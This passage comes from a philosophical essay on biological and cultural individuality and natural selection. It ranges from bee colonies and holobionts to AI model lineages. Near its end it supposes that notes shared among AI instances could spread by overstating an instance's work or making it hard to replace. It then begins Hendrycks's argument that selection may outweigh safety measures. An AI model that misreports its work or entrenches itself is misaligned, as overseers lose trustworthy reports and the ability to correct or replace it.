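| Buffalo herd | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Honey bee colony (not in the diagram) | unclear | high | well above a herd |

The words in the last row are based on Godfrey-Smith's remarks in *Individuals* that the queen and drones reproduce while the workers do not, and that a bee colony is much more integrated than a buffalo herd. Ryan (2016), in *The Evolution of Biological Individuality by Social Niche Construction*, says the colony also has a bottleneck, because a single queen who has mated once founds it and lays almost all the eggs. This oversimplifies how honey bees reproduce. Their queens mate with many males, and a swarm of workers leaves with the queen to start a new colony. The colony therefore never shrinks to one bee, although its later workers all have the same mother.

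*Gonium* and *Volvox* show that these features can change separately. According to *In the Light of Evolution* (2007), *Gonium* forms a sheet of 8 to 32 cells that are all alike, and cells specialised for body functions appear only in the larger colonies of this family. *Volvox* has such cells. Both algae score 1 for B, but *Gonium* scores 0 for G and *Volvox* scores 1.

### One ranking or several?

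Two collectives in the table can be ranked without further judgement if one scores at least as high as the other on all three features. This is true of 24 of the 28 possible pairs among the eight scored collectives. For example, a human scores at least as high as every other collective on each feature, and a buffalo herd scores no higher than any other on each. The four pairs without a clear order are oak and *Volvox*, aspen and *Volvox*, aspen and *Gonium*, and slime mould and *Gonium*.

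A biologist can rank these pairs only by deciding how much each feature matters. The aspen scores higher than *Gonium*, 2 to 1½, if all three features count equally, but *Gonium* scores higher, 3½ to 3, if the bottleneck counts three times as much as each of the others. Godfrey-Smith gives no weights, and a single set for every organism would be hard to justify.

A different measure might not settle the ranking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes a map that places groups by how much cooperation and conflict they contain. On that map, the slime mould *Dictyostelium* has more cooperation than *Gonium* but also more conflict, so neither clearly ranks above the other there either. Clarke's ratio would give each of them a single number, but that number could change depending on which trait and generation a biologist measured.

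### Plants and other awkward life cycles

The table scores ways of reproducing, not species. An aspen trunk scores ½ for B when it grows from a root, but an aspen grown from seed starts as one cell, as an oak does.

The difference can affect heredity for centuries. Pinot meunier, a grape traditionally used for champagne, is a close relative of Pinot noir with a mutation in the outermost of the three cell layers at its growing tips. Pollen and ovules come from the second layer, so seeds can't carry the mutation. But growers propagate the plant by cuttings, which contain all three layers. This wide bottleneck allows a mixture of cell lineages to persist from plant to plant. Godfrey-Smith observes that an outer-layer cell in a French vine is therefore more closely related to outer-layer cells in New Zealand than to the second-layer cells beside it.

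An oak has a narrow bottleneck but only partial reproductive specialisation. Each branch grows from its own tip and produces its own flowers, so a mutation in the tip can reach the pollen and acorns. In an old tree, the cells that produce pollen on two different branches may have last shared an ancestor hundreds of years ago. The tree is one integrated plant, but its branches keep some capacity to evolve separately, so a score of ½ for G fits fairly well.

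Ferns are harder to assess on H than on B. The leafy plant releases single-celled spores, and each spore can grow into a small, flat plant that produces eggs or sperm. A fertilised egg then grows into another leafy fern. The cycle passes through a single cell twice, so it has two clear bottlenecks. But if each bottleneck begins a new individual, a fern looks nothing like its offspring and resembles its grandchildren, so a biologist would have to compare every second generation. Godfrey-Smith concludes that parent and offspring need not be especially similar for selection to work, as long as the form reliably returns.

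Even a single-cell bottleneck doesn't guarantee a genetically uniform body. Marmosets usually bear twins from two separate eggs. Each twin begins as one cell, but the embryos exchange cells in the womb, so each is born with a mixture of both twins' cells.

### How a whole weakens selection among its parts

Godfrey-Smith describes an animal's cells as partly "de-Darwinized", meaning that the evolution of the whole animal weakened the features that make selection among its cells significant.

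His population scores show which features changed. Ryan notes that cells in a human body still have high H, because they copy their DNA faithfully. The bottleneck keeps V low, and S is low because a cell's position determines whether it joins the germ line. Dennett adds that α has fallen too, since body cells no longer compete as their single-celled ancestors did, except in cancer.

V is low but not zero. Godfrey-Smith assumes a mutation rate of 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ per letter of DNA at each cell division. With 6 × 10⁹ letters in a human cell, that makes about 1.8 mutations per division. Two cells that are each 40 divisions away from their common ancestor would then differ in about 144 places:

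1.8 × 40 × 2 = 144

Most of these differences would be in DNA that doesn't code for proteins, but the process never stops, which is why he says cells are only partly de-Darwinized.

The scores for collectives and for populations are therefore connected. A high B for the animal lowers V among its cells, and a high G lowers S. Clarke's concept of policing largely overlaps with this, but Godfrey-Smith's version also records which conditions a whole has weakened and which it has left unchanged.

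### Named features or functions?

Godfrey-Smith names particular features of collectives, whereas Clarke defines individuals only by what their mechanisms do. Sterner calls Godfrey-Smith's position a middle ground, because it combines abstract conditions for selection with structures that biologists can look for. Sterner argues that this position serves biologists better in four tasks.

Clarke's account makes it hard to classify an unfamiliar organism, because biologists have no ready-made method for measuring a capacity to undergo selection, though they can often find out whether something grows from a single cell. Her account also makes it hard to decide what belongs to the group. Sterner imagines a heritable parasite in a clump of genetically identical cells. If the parasite counts as a member, the clump contains two competing types and is less of an individual, but if it counts as part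 of the surroundings, the clump's individuality is unaffected. Clarke's definition allows either answer because it leaves open where individuating mechanisms must lie.

Named features also help biologists choose a model. If a collective has a germ line, most of its cells will have no long-term descendants, so their average fitness is a poor guide to the fitness of the whole. A biologist then knows to measure the whole's reproduction separately. Knowing only that something meets Clarke's definition to a small degree may not help a biologist choose a model.

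A third task is comparing species. A researcher studying how the environment affects lifespan has to decide whether to record the age of a coral colony or of each small polyp in it. Sterner thinks bottlenecks and germ lines support such comparisons because they have similar effects in very different organisms. Clarke's functional category might include things with little in common beyond the capacity to undergo selection.

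The fourth task is explaining how new kinds of individual evolve. Ending selection among the parts does not ensure that the wholes can adapt. Suppose a group of 100 cells reproduces when every cell divides and sends one daughter to each of two new groups. If one cell had a useful mutation, each new group and all its descendants would still have only one mutant cell in 100. If new groups grew from single cells instead, any group founded by the mutant would have the mutation in every cell.

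These are good reasons to look for B, G and I, but they don't show that every individual must have them. Sterner concedes that Godfrey-Smith never explains why these three features matter and no others. Clarke doesn't privilege any feature because she thinks individuality is multiply realizable. Her examples in *The Multiple Realizability of Biological Individuals* include small RNA molecules that silence stretches of DNA that can copy themselves around the genome, and a mother's control over her embryo's early development. Godfrey-Smith's three scores don't measure either of these separately.

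Biofilms are a test case for this disagreement. They are layers of bacteria, often of several species, held together on a surface by a carbohydrate matrix. Sterner cites an argument by Marc Ereshefsky and Makmiller Pedroso that biofilms reach a fairly high level of individuality without a genetic bottleneck or a single line of descent, partly because their members become more alike by exchanging genes. If Ereshefsky and Pedroso are right, a low score for B would be misleading.

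Godfrey-Smith's own population scores offer a way to decide. B, G and I matter because of how they affect selection among the wholes and among their parts, so a biologist could check directly whether biofilms differ, found new biofilms and pass on their differences. If they do, a missing bottleneck shouldn't disqualify them. Clarke's definition is therefore better, but Godfrey-Smith's features are good evidence in organisms whose life cycles biologists already understand. They are weaker evidence in collectives with unfamiliar forms of inheritance, including human cultures and teams of AI agents, where a bottleneck may not have the effect it has in an animal.

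## Must a thing that is selected be an individual?

Clarke and Godfrey-Smith disagree about which features matter, but both identify individuals by asking what natural selection can act on. They rely on a connection between selection and individuality that the philosopher David Hull defended from the late 1970s. Selection sorts things into those that die early and those that live long enough to leave successors. Hull reasoned that only distinct, coherent objects can be sorted in this way, so genes, organisms and even species must all be individuals. He later wrote that individuality is "inherent in selection processes, not incidental to them". Prieto calls this view the Individuality Assumption.

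In *Individuality and Aggregativity* (2017), Chauvier says he sees no compelling reason to accept that a thing that is selected must be an individual. A unit of selection must have some kind of unity, but an organised society has unity too, and it is still many people. He holds that an individual must exist in its own right, as Socrates does but his nose does not, must be impossible to divide into several things of the same kind, and must have something that sets it apart from everything else.

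The giant fungus in Michigan isn't indivisible, because someone could cut it into pieces that would each go on living. Biologists could loosen the concept of an individual to include it, but Chauvier thinks they could instead call it an aggregate, meaning many living things that do better together. He argues that natural selection can preserve a stable aggregate without turning it into an individual. This argument puts the burden of proof on Hull's side but doesn't show that Hull was wrong.

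### Roles in selection

In a review article submitted for publication in December 2025, Prieto argues against Hull in more detail. He defines individuality by three properties that come in degrees. A thing has unity if its parts hold together within some boundary, identity if it is distinct from other things and stays the same thing over time, and autonomy if it exists in its own right and not just as part of something else. He then asks how much of each property a thing needs to take part in selection.

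Whether a thing that is selected must be an individual depends on its role in selection. Lewontin's unit of selection varies, succeeds or fails, and passes on its traits. Hull and the biologist Richard Dawkins separated the role of interacting with the environment from that of accounting for inheritance. The philosopher Elisabeth Lloyd added the role of accumulating adaptations. The distinction is easy to miss in a rabbit, which fills all these roles.

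| Role | What a thing in this role does | Individuality it needs, according to Prieto |
|---|---|---|
| Interactor | Meets the environment as a whole and does better or worse as a result | A little unity |
| Replicator | Has a structure that other machinery can copy, as a gene does | Identity only |
| Reproducer | Passes on some of its own material and the capacity to develop | Much identity, some unity and autonomy |
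| Reconstitutor | Reappears each generation when its elements come together again | None |
| Bearer of adaptations | Has traits that selection built up over many generations | A low degree of all three |
| Agent | Has many such traits, which all serve one overall goal | A high degree of all three |

It can be hard to decide what fills a role, such as the bearer of an adaptation. A honey bee's sting is barbed, so it usually stays in the attacker's skin and tears out of the bee, which dies. The detached sting keeps pumping venom and releases a scent that attracts other bees. The sting is clearly an adaptation, but biologists can explain it in two ways. If it evolved because a dying bee protects relatives that carry the same genes, the bee bears the adaptation. If it evolved because it helps colonies survive at their workers' expense, the colony does. The two explanations are often mathematically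 equivalent, so biologists need further evidence about causes to choose between them.

Prieto concludes that most of these roles require very little individuality, and autonomy least of all. But his table lists the minimum each definition requires, not what biologists find in real units of selection, and he accepts that complex adaptations tend to occur in cohesive, lasting things. His analysis therefore counts against the claim that units of selection must be individuals, but it leaves open whether they usually are.

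### Hosts and their microbes

A holobiont is a host and all the microbes that live in and on it. According to *Some theoretical insights into the hologenome theory of evolution*, the theory's fundamental assumption is that holobionts are units of selection, although its defenders don't claim that holobionts are the only units or the main ones. Skillings argued in 2016 that most holobionts are more like communities than organisms. He thinks they are neither evolutionary individuals nor units of selection, except perhaps in rare cases.

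Part of this disagreement disappears once we distinguish interactors from reproducers. The Hawaiian bobtail squid houses *Vibrio* bacteria whose light helps to camouflage it, so the squid and its bacteria can succeed or fail together, but young squid collect their bacteria from the sea. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Godfrey-Smith counts the squid and its bacteria as one organism but not as a Darwinian individual, his term for a member of a Darwinian population, because the combination has no parent-offspring lineage of the right kind. The squid and its bacteria may therefore be an interactor without being a reproducer. An aphid and its *Buchnera* bacteria can be both, because the aphid inherits the bacteria and the combination does have such a lineage.

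Hazelwood (2025), in *Beanbag Holobionts*, traces what remains of the dispute to two accounts of natural selection. One requires stable lineages, so it excludes most holobionts. The other requires only stable traits, so a combination that reliably reappears might qualify, even when each host has to reassemble it.

### The song and the singer

The biologist Ford Doolittle and the philosopher Austin Booth took the second idea further in 2017 with the slogan "it's the song, not the singer". The song is a pattern of interaction, and the singers are the organisms that carry it out. In a cow's stomach, for example, microbes break down plant fibre in a series of steps. The same steps can recur in another cow even if different species perform them. Unlike the microbes, the pattern has no parents or offspring.

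A song is a reconstitutor in Prieto's table. It needs no boundary and does not exist apart from the organisms that perform it, so Hull's assumption would be false if songs could undergo selection. But a pattern can reappear in every generation without being able to evolve.

Suppose 50 cows have an efficient digestive pattern and leave three calves each, while 50 others have a poor one and leave two each. If every calf has an even chance of developing either pattern, 125 of the 250 calves will be efficient. That is still half, so selection has changed nothing. If 80% of calves instead develop the same pattern as their mother, the number of efficient calves is

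150 × 0.8 + 100 × 0.2 = 140

and their share rises to 56%. The calves don't have to inherit their mother's microbes for this to happen, but something has to make them resemble her. If her genes do it by favouring certain microbes, a biologist can treat the pattern as a trait of the cow and go on counting cows.

*Modeling the Role of the Microbiome in Evolution* describes a simulation that combines the two ideas. Only the holobionts whose hosts perform best reach the next generation, regardless of which microbes contribute to that performance. This illustrates how selection can preserve a function whichever organisms carry it out. But the successful holobionts also copy all their microbial networks, so they have offspring in the ordinary sense, and the simulation doesn't show that a function can evolve without lineages.

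A song might still spread by recruitment. If its products fed more organisms able to perform its steps, it could displace a rival song without leaving offspring. Prieto cites an argument by Sébastien Ibanez that ecosystems can evolve in a similar way if something makes later ones resemble earlier ones. This possibility is coherent and is the most serious threat to Hull's view. To confirm it, biologists would need to find rival songs that tend to recreate themselves and show that one replaced another because of how it worked.

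### Individuality or evolvability?

Prieto also argues that theories of evolutionary individuality are really about evolvability, the capacity to evolve by natural selection. He thinks integration is the only one of Godfrey-Smith's three scores for collectives that measures individuality in the ordinary sense. Genes can belong to Darwinian populations without any integration. In Clarke's latest book, evolutionary potential is the property that comes in degrees. Prieto suggests that both philosophers could write "unit" instead of "individual".

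He is largely right about the word "individual", because a biologist's forecast about aphids will be the same whether she calls each insect an individual or a unit. But this does little to weaken Clarke's argument from prediction, because a thing can be worth counting without having much autonomy.

Hull's defenders can also make a weaker claim. To find out whether one type leaves more successors than another, a biologist must be able to tell parents from offspring and one offspring from the next. Godfrey-Smith requires no more than this, saying in a passage Prieto quotes that we need to know "who came from whom, and roughly where one begins and another ends". Whatever undergoes selection by reproducing must therefore be an individual in this thin sense. But this is much weaker than what Hull wanted, since Socrates's nose is also easy to count. The claim also wouldn't cover a song that spread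 by recruitment.

Clarke could also reject Prieto's scale, because she denies that being an individual, in the most general sense, comes in degrees. On her view, a wolf and a pack of wolves could both be individuals without qualification and differ only in how well they fit a narrower category such as "evolutionary individual". Prieto replies that if unity, identity and autonomy come in degrees, individuality must too. His reply is convincing if those properties define individuality, but he says his definition may not be the best available.

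Chauvier's objection doesn't depend on this dispute. Even if being one thing is all or nothing, we still need to explain why a pack that can undergo selection is one thing and not several wolves that do well together. Clarke's mechanisms explain why selection acts on the pack's members jointly, but she would need a further argument to show that the members therefore make up a single object. She can decide what to count and make forecasts without that argument, and needs it only if she also wants to say what exists.

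### Which concept should come first?

Many philosophers now accept that biology has several legitimate concepts of an individual. On Thomas Pradeu's version of the immune view, the microbes that an organism's immune system tolerates are part of the organism. The metabolic view, which Dupré developed with O'Malley, also allows individuals made up of several species. On organisational views, an individual is made up of parts that depend on one another and together keep the whole going. All three can include the gut bacteria that Clarke's concept leaves out.

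In *The Units of Life*, Clarke accepts that other concepts of individuality are useful but cautiously ranks the evolutionary one above them. According to Dupré, her reason is that scientists can use it for a wider variety of purposes. She would rather treat metabolism as a process in which individuals take part than as a basis for counting them. Dupré thinks Clarke's own concept has trouble with counting, and he replies that evolution has little immediate relevance to most work in molecular biology, physiology or ecology.

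Dupré has the stronger argument here. A doctor treating a gut infection needs to know which bacteria the patient depends on, and it makes no difference to the treatment whether the patient's children will inherit them. Clarke's concept should come first when the question is how a population will evolve. To rank it first for biology as a whole, she would have to compare how useful each concept is across many fields. The importance of natural selection isn't enough to justify that ranking.

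### Selection and minds

Yeast undergoes selection, though nobody supposes that it thinks. A unit of selection also need not be an agent in the philosopher Samir Okasha's sense, which the table uses. He requires an agent's evolved traits to work together towards one overall goal, but selection can act on a group whose members still compete fiercely. An agent in this sense need not think either. An oak can be one, because its roots, leaves and bark may all serve its survival and reproduction.

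A thing can also think without being a unit of selection. Clarke doesn't count a mule as an evolutionary individual, but a mule learns, remembers and finds its way home, and its mind is no less unified than a horse's.

*From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration* (Shi, 2026) applies this distinction to people who work with AI. Paul Rainey and Michael Hochberg asked in 2025 whether humans and AI could together become a new evolutionary individual. Shi argues that to become a cognitive individual, they would also have to jointly maintain and revise representations of the world. Information would have to pass in both directions and change how each partner processes it. The shared content would have to outlast the exchange, be available for different kinds of task, and change when it turned out to be wrong.

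By this standard, a driver who can't get anywhere without a navigation system is still only using an aid. Shi describes five levels of integration, from occasional tool use to a fully shared cognitive system. Long-running AI agents that keep records of their work with a person may reach the fourth level, where each partner's next action depends on their joint history. Shi says nobody has established a case of the fifth. Evidence for it would include a person's memories changing the AI's record, and the AI's retrieval of that record measurably changing what the person later remembers.

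Shi presents these criteria, which are modelled on human language and memory for events, as a theoretical choice. A mind organised very differently might fail them, so they are better suited to detecting human-like thought than to ruling out other kinds. But the separation between minds and units of selection doesn't depend on the criteria, because yeast and mules already show it.

The same separation applies to AI systems. A saved note that spreads from one AI instance to others can undergo selection, even though it has no thoughts. Conversely, a writer and an AI assistant might share a memory for thirty years and pass every one of Shi's tests, but if no later partnership inherited anything from theirs, selection could not act on such partnerships. A researcher who found that a team of AI agents reasoned as a single system would still have to find out whether such teams leave successors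 that resemble them.

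## Do technologies and cultural variants form Darwinian populations?

A toolmaker makes each new hammer, perhaps after studying an old hammer or a drawing of one. This reliance on an outside maker doesn't alone rule out selection, since viruses also need outside machinery to reproduce. But a researcher treating hammers as a Darwinian population has to say which earlier hammer each one came from, what it inherited, and whether inherited differences affect how many later hammers toolmakers base on it.

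| Item | Possible parent | Possible offspring | Heritable difference | Fitness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool | The tool a maker copies | The new tool | Shape of the head | Number of later tools that makers model on it |
| Word | One speaker's way of saying it | A learner's way of saying it | A vowel | Number of learners who pick it up from that speaker |
| Practice | One fisherman's way of tying a net | An apprentice's way | The knot | Number of apprentices who adopt it |
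| Software | The program a developer copies | The modified copy | A changed line of code | Number of later programs that start from it |

Fitness here counts successors of the item, not children of the people who use it. A childless fisherman who teaches his knot to ten apprentices can leave ten successors to it. The entries in the table are only candidates, though. A child hears most words from many speakers, so the child's pronunciation of a word may have no definite parent.

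A trend in people's habits isn't enough to show that habits have undergone selection. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cultural Evolution* describes how an evolutionary psychologist might explain the recent rise in obesity. On this explanation, people inherited a genetic taste for fatty food from ancestors who seldom found any, and fatty food has become easier to get. Eating habits could change in this way even if nobody copied anyone.

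### One teacher or many sources

Suppose 20 of a village's 100 fishermen tie their nets with a strong knot and the other 80 use a weak one. Each apprentice learns from one fisherman and copies his knot exactly. If fishermen with strong nets attract two apprentices each and the rest attract one, the strong knot's share rises from 20% to 33% among the apprentices (40 of 120), and to 50% in the next generation (80 of 160). Every apprentice's knot has one identifiable parent and resembles it, so the knots meet all of Lewontin's conditions.

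Suppose each new baker in the village decides how long to let dough rise by averaging the times of ten established bakers, chosen at random. A baker who waits an hour longer than the rest lengthens a learner's time by only six minutes, and nine other bakers could equally be called the learner's parent. The variance in rising times falls to a tenth of its original value among the new bakers, and to a hundredth a generation later. The average can still shift if learners consult successful bakers more often, but the bakers soon differ too little for selection to have much effect.

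A learner could instead take the flour from one baker's recipe and the oven temperature from another's. The new recipe would again have no single parent, but each instruction would have one. Selection might then act on the instructions even though it could not act on whole recipes.

According to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Godfrey-Smith's 2009 book also treats the pattern of copying as decisive. He thinks culture stops being Darwinian once people "combine too many sources of information" and use what they learn too intelligently. He also thinks Darwinian models apply less well as power becomes more unequal. If a song spreads because its record company can afford more advertising, its success depends little on the song itself, so the population of songs scores low on intrinsic character.

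Intelligence can break the link between a cultural variant and its parent even when the learner has only one teacher. An apprentice who works out the strongest knot from the properties of rope will tie that knot whatever his teacher tied. In *SFI Cultural Evolution Workshop*, his summary of a 2014 meeting, Godfrey-Smith accepts that good options can recur and designs can improve this way, without imitation and selection.

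### Does culture need exact copies?

Richard Dawkins suggested that culture has its own replicators, which he called memes. *Universal Darwinism and Human History* describes a meme as something like a song or a fashion that spreads by imitation and competes for a place in people's minds. Dawkins expected any new kind of replicator to "take over" and start a new kind of evolution. A replicator-based account seems to need accurate copying, since a tune can't accumulate improvements if every singer alters it.

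Robert Boyd, Peter Richerson and Joseph Henrich deny that cultural evolution needs exact replicators. In *The cultural evolution of technology*, they argue that the gradual improvement of tools played a crucial role in humanity's spread across the globe. According to Godfrey-Smith, they reason that individuals understand too little about their complex tools to have designed them, so improvements must have accumulated because people pass on good variants more often than bad ones.

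Henrich and Boyd (2002) show mathematically that a population can preserve a practice accurately even if individuals copy it badly. This could happen, for example, if learners copy the majority. Suppose everyone in a village ties the strong knot, but a learner who watches one fisherman tie it mistakes it for the weak one 20% of the time. If learners instead watch five fishermen and adopt the knot they think they saw most often, only about 6% get it wrong. With nine fishermen, about 2% do.

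Copying the majority protects the village's tradition, but it also means the knot has no single parent. A learner who follows the majority of nine fishermen hasn't inherited the knot from any one of them, and would seldom copy a rare improvement. Because copying the majority makes villagers alike and can keep neighbouring villages different, it may do more for selection among villages than for selection among knots. Selection among villages would also require that villages have some way of leaving successors.

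The anthropologist Dan Sperber and his colleagues think people usually reconstruct what they learn. Someone who hears a folk tale remembers the gist, and when retelling it fills the gaps with whatever seems natural. These reconstructions tend to move towards certain forms, which Sperber calls "attractors". Some attractors may come from general human psychology, and others from earlier culture.

Claidière, Scott-Phillips and Sperber (2014), in *How Darwinian is cultural evolution?*, distinguish three nested types of model. Evolutionary models, the broadest type, track changes in how common different cultural items are. Selectional models explain these changes by selection, and replicative models, the narrowest type, also assume that the items replicate. Claidière and his co-authors accept that selectional models have brought substantial progress, but object that such models leave out how people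 reconstruct what they learn.

Acerbi, Charbonneau and colleagues (2021) argue in *Culture without copying or selection* that reconstruction alone can keep a culture stable. Suppose a tale's natural length is ten minutes, and each reteller halves the difference between that length and the length of the version he heard. Over four retellings, a 26-minute version shrinks to 18, 14, 12 and then 11 minutes, while a two-minute version grows to 9.5 minutes. The tale keeps roughly the same length for generations, but differences between versions soon fade, so selection has no lasting differences to act on.

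The outcome changes if there are two attractors. Suppose listeners retell any fairly happy ending as completely happy and any fairly sad ending as completely sad. Reconstruction then corrects errors and keeps two distinct types of tale in circulation. In Henrich and Boyd's model, strong attractors likewise turn continuous variation into a few separate types, and even weak selection then determines which type wins.

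The dispute is therefore partly about how many attractors there are and whether learners stay close to the one they first met, both of which can vary between practices. Godfrey-Smith thinks the workshop left open whether Sperber's account of individuals conflicts with Boyd's account of populations. He also thinks much depends on how well people understand what they are doing. At the workshop, the philosopher Kim Sterelny stressed teaching and apprenticeship, which involve more understanding than blind imitation does. Godfrey-Smith treats culture as more Darwinian when people understand little, no central authority directs change, and changes come in small steps.

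### Cornets and psalteries

The paleontologist Niles Eldredge collects cornets, brass instruments similar to trumpets, and has tried to draw their family tree. *Cornets* (2013), a blog post about the project, reports that an early version of the tree compared 36 instruments on 17 features. This version looked more like a bush than a tree, because new features appeared in many lineages in quick succession. Around 1855, for example, the Paris maker Antoine Courtois moved the bell, the flared end of the tube, from the right of the valves to the left. Other makers then adopted the new position on cheaper cornets that still had an older type of valve. Animals rarely acquire a feature from another species in this way.

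In 2007 Eldredge and Ilya Tëmkin published a network of 39 cornets instead. They analysed the same data with two methods that build trees and one that allows branches to join. They then added the joining branches to one of the trees, keeping only those supported by at least one feature in the other tree-building analysis. The writer of the blog post doubts that anyone else could repeat this procedure. The network is therefore better evidence that makers borrowed from one another than of who borrowed what.

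Tëmkin and Eldredge also studied the Baltic psaltery, a plucked instrument similar to a zither, and drew its history as a tree. Veloz, Tëmkin and Gabora (2012), in *A Conceptual Network-Based Approach to Inferring the Cultural Evolutionary History*, compared 15 psalteries, two of them medieval, by linking each to the one it most resembled. Links based on physical features mostly grouped the instruments by their makers' language family, but links based on symbolic features, such as those with a ritual meaning, followed geography more closely. Veloz and colleagues suggest that masters taught construction to apprentices who spoke their language, while decorative designs could spread between neighbours.

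If this is right, the body of a psaltery has a fairly clear line of descent and its decoration has a different one. But 15 instruments are a small sample, and the links show resemblance, which can arise without descent. The results also depend on how much weight each kind of feature receives. With equal weights, the medieval instruments were closest to those of the Baltic peoples, but when symbolic features made up three quarters of the total weight, they were closest to the Finnic ones.

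### Family trees of AI models

Developers who adapt an open AI model often record which model they started from. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) used these records to trace family trees among the 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. One language model from IBM had 18 direct offspring, five fine-tuned and 13 quantized, meaning that their weights were stored less precisely to save memory. Only two of the 18, both fine-tuned, had offspring of their own. The family contained 147 models in five generations, and some lineages on the site were nearly 40 generations deep.

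To measure inheritance, Laufer and his co-authors compared the labels describing each fine-tuned model, such as its licence, languages and task. Models in the same family had more similar labels than models chosen at random. But siblings resembled each other more than they resembled their parent, which random mutation would not produce. If a parent has 100 labels and ten change at random in each offspring, an offspring differs from its parent in ten labels and from a sibling in about 19. If every developer changes the same ten labels in the same way, the siblings are identical but still differ from their parent in ten labels.

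Changes between parent and offspring models tended to go in the same direction. The licence differed in about 15% of roughly 320,000 parent-offspring pairs, and 84% of those changes fitted a single order that ran broadly from restrictive to more open licences. Developers often replaced the licence of Google's Gemma models with one that had fewer conditions, even though Gemma's terms require anyone who passes on a derived model to include the original agreement. The task changed in 23% of pairs, again mostly in a consistent order.

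These labels are a poor substitute for DNA. A developer can change a licence label without altering the model's weights. A fine-tuned model inherits those weights, but the researchers didn't compare them. Sibling models may also look alike partly because the same software wrote their descriptions. About 30% of derived models have documentation containing a phrase such as "automatically generated".

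Parentage is much clearer among these models than among cornets, and the models plainly differ in how many offspring they have. But Laufer and colleagues didn't test whether a model's inherited traits affect how many offspring it has, so the family trees establish descent but not selection. They also left out merged models, which combine the weights of two or more parents. Merges are still fairly rare, but if they became common, nearly every model on the site could be connected in one large network.

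### Changes made on purpose

Genetic mutations don't arise because an organism needs them, whereas developers change a model with a purpose in mind. *Evolutionary ethnobiology and cultural evolution* explains that researchers call cultural inheritance Lamarckian because people can alter what they learn before passing it on. The name comes from the naturalist Jean-Baptiste Lamarck, who thought organisms passed on traits they had acquired during life.

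Lewontin's conditions don't require variation to be random, so purposeful changes don't rule out selection. They do make it harder to recognise. Suppose 60 of 100 models have a restrictive licence and every model has exactly four offspring. If a quarter of the offspring of restrictive models switch to an open licence and 5% of the others switch the opposite way, the share with restrictive licences falls from 60% to 47%:

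0.6 × 0.75 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.47

No model has left more successors than another, so there has been no selection. The full Price equation has a separate term for this change between parents and offspring. The licence trend on Hugging Face belongs under that term because researchers found it by comparing models with their parents.

Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, model how purposeful change affects the speed of adaptation. Individuals in a large lineage choose between two actions. In each generation the environment rewards the first action with probability p and the second with probability 1 − p, and individuals that chose the other action leave no offspring. A lineage in which everyone takes the first action dies out the first time the environment rewards the second. The lineage grows fastest in the long run if the share taking the first action, f, equals p. Otherwise,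 its expected logarithm of growth falls short in each generation by

p × log(p ÷ f) + (1 − p) × log((1 − p) ÷ (1 − f))

If p is 0.7 and f is 0.5, the loss is about 0.08 per generation. After ten generations, such a lineage will typically be less than half the size of one with the best mixture.

Lo and Zhao compare three ways of reducing this loss after the environment changes. In the Darwinian version, f is fixed in each lineage and the better lineages gradually become more common. This can take arbitrarily long if the best behaviour is initially rare. In the Lamarckian version, individuals also learn and pass on what they learn. In the agent-directed version, individuals generate several variants of themselves, evaluate them, keep the best for further learning, and decide how many variants to try. If learning is effective enough, the agent-directed version adapts fastest and the Darwinian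 version slowest. Trying more variants always helps, but on hard problems the benefit approaches a ceiling.

Faster adaptation can also go in the wrong direction. If the agents' evaluation wrongly favours an f of 0.5 when p is 0.7, they approach 0.5, and having more variants only gets them there sooner. They keep losing about 0.08 per generation even though their measured performance improves. Selection on actual reproduction can eventually correct this, though perhaps slowly.

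All three versions assume that each individual has one parent, so the model can't show whether real AI systems form lineages. Some systems clearly do. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, which Lo and Zhao give as an example, AI agents modify their own code, test the variants and keep the successful ones for later generations. A researcher can identify each agent's parent and the code it inherited. But as such agents get better at choosing useful changes, selection explains less of their improvement.

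### Retraining without offspring

*Autogenic transitions in individuality* argues that present-day language models mostly change without reproducing. Retraining a model keeps its earlier improvements and adds new ones, so one continuing system accumulates changes in a Lamarckian way. Rainey calls this "persistence without descent". Godfrey-Smith makes a similar point about highly centralised societies, which can improve by trial and error but then resemble an individual that learns.

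Suppose a company replaces version 1 of a model with version 2, and later version 2 with version 3. These versions do not form a Darwinian population, even if we call version 2 the offspring of version 1, because each has exactly one successor and no rivals. But suppose the company trains five candidates from version 1, releases the best, and then trains five more from the winner. The candidates in each round share a parent, differ from one another, and leave different numbers of successors. Selection acts among them, although the company does the selecting. Persistence without descent therefore describes a way of developing a model, and a company could change that method without changing what kind of system the model is.

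Rainey suggests that AI could also give lineages to things that now lack them. Businesses differ and compete, but they don't ordinarily reproduce. If a business stored its routines, knowledge and decision rules in an AI system, someone could copy that system into a new business, which might resemble the old one. Market competition could then begin to select among such businesses for their ability to leave successors.

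### Which items qualify?

Nettle (2017), in *Hanging On To The Edges*, thinks the main obstacle to a unified Darwinian theory of culture is how much cultural cases differ, since some are close to genetic inheritance and others are not. *Selection, adaptation, inheritance and design in human culture* adds that anyone can define "Darwinian" broadly enough to include a favourite case, so the useful test is whether the label helps researchers understand that case. That is a good reason to judge each kind of item separately.

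| Kind of item | Darwinian population? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Technique that each apprentice copies from one master | Yes, if masters with better techniques attract more apprentices | Clear parentage and lasting differences |
| Practice averaged from many sources | Marginal at best | No single parent, and differences quickly shrink |
| Folk tale with one strong attractor | No, or only briefly | Retelling removes differences between versions |
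| Manufactured instrument such as a cornet | Marginal as a whole, possibly stronger for single features | Makers combine features from many models |
| Fine-tuned open AI model | A good candidate | Clear parentage, but no evidence yet that inherited traits affect the number of offspring |
| Program variants in an automated search | Yes | Recorded parentage, inherited code and repeated selection |
| Single AI system that its developer retrains | No | Accumulated change without competing lineages |

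Text that AI agents save and share could belong in more than one row. If an operator copies a useful note unchanged from one AI instance to others, the note has a clear parent, like the fisherman's knot. But a summary that an instance writes after reading a hundred notes has no single parent, and an unusual idea from one of the notes may be left out.

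## Would selection make AI agents selfish, and at which level?

Operators usually copy a note from one AI instance to others because the note has proved useful. But a note could also spread because it makes an instance's work look better than it is, or makes the instance hard to replace. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety expects selection to spread traits like these through AI systems in general.

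### Hendrycks's argument

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues from two premises.

1. Competition selects among AIs. Companies and armed forces will adopt and copy whichever AIs help them win. AIs will meet Lewontin's conditions, and selection among them may come to outweigh developers' safety measures.
2. Natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour. It produces altruism only under special conditions, which won't hold between AIs and people.
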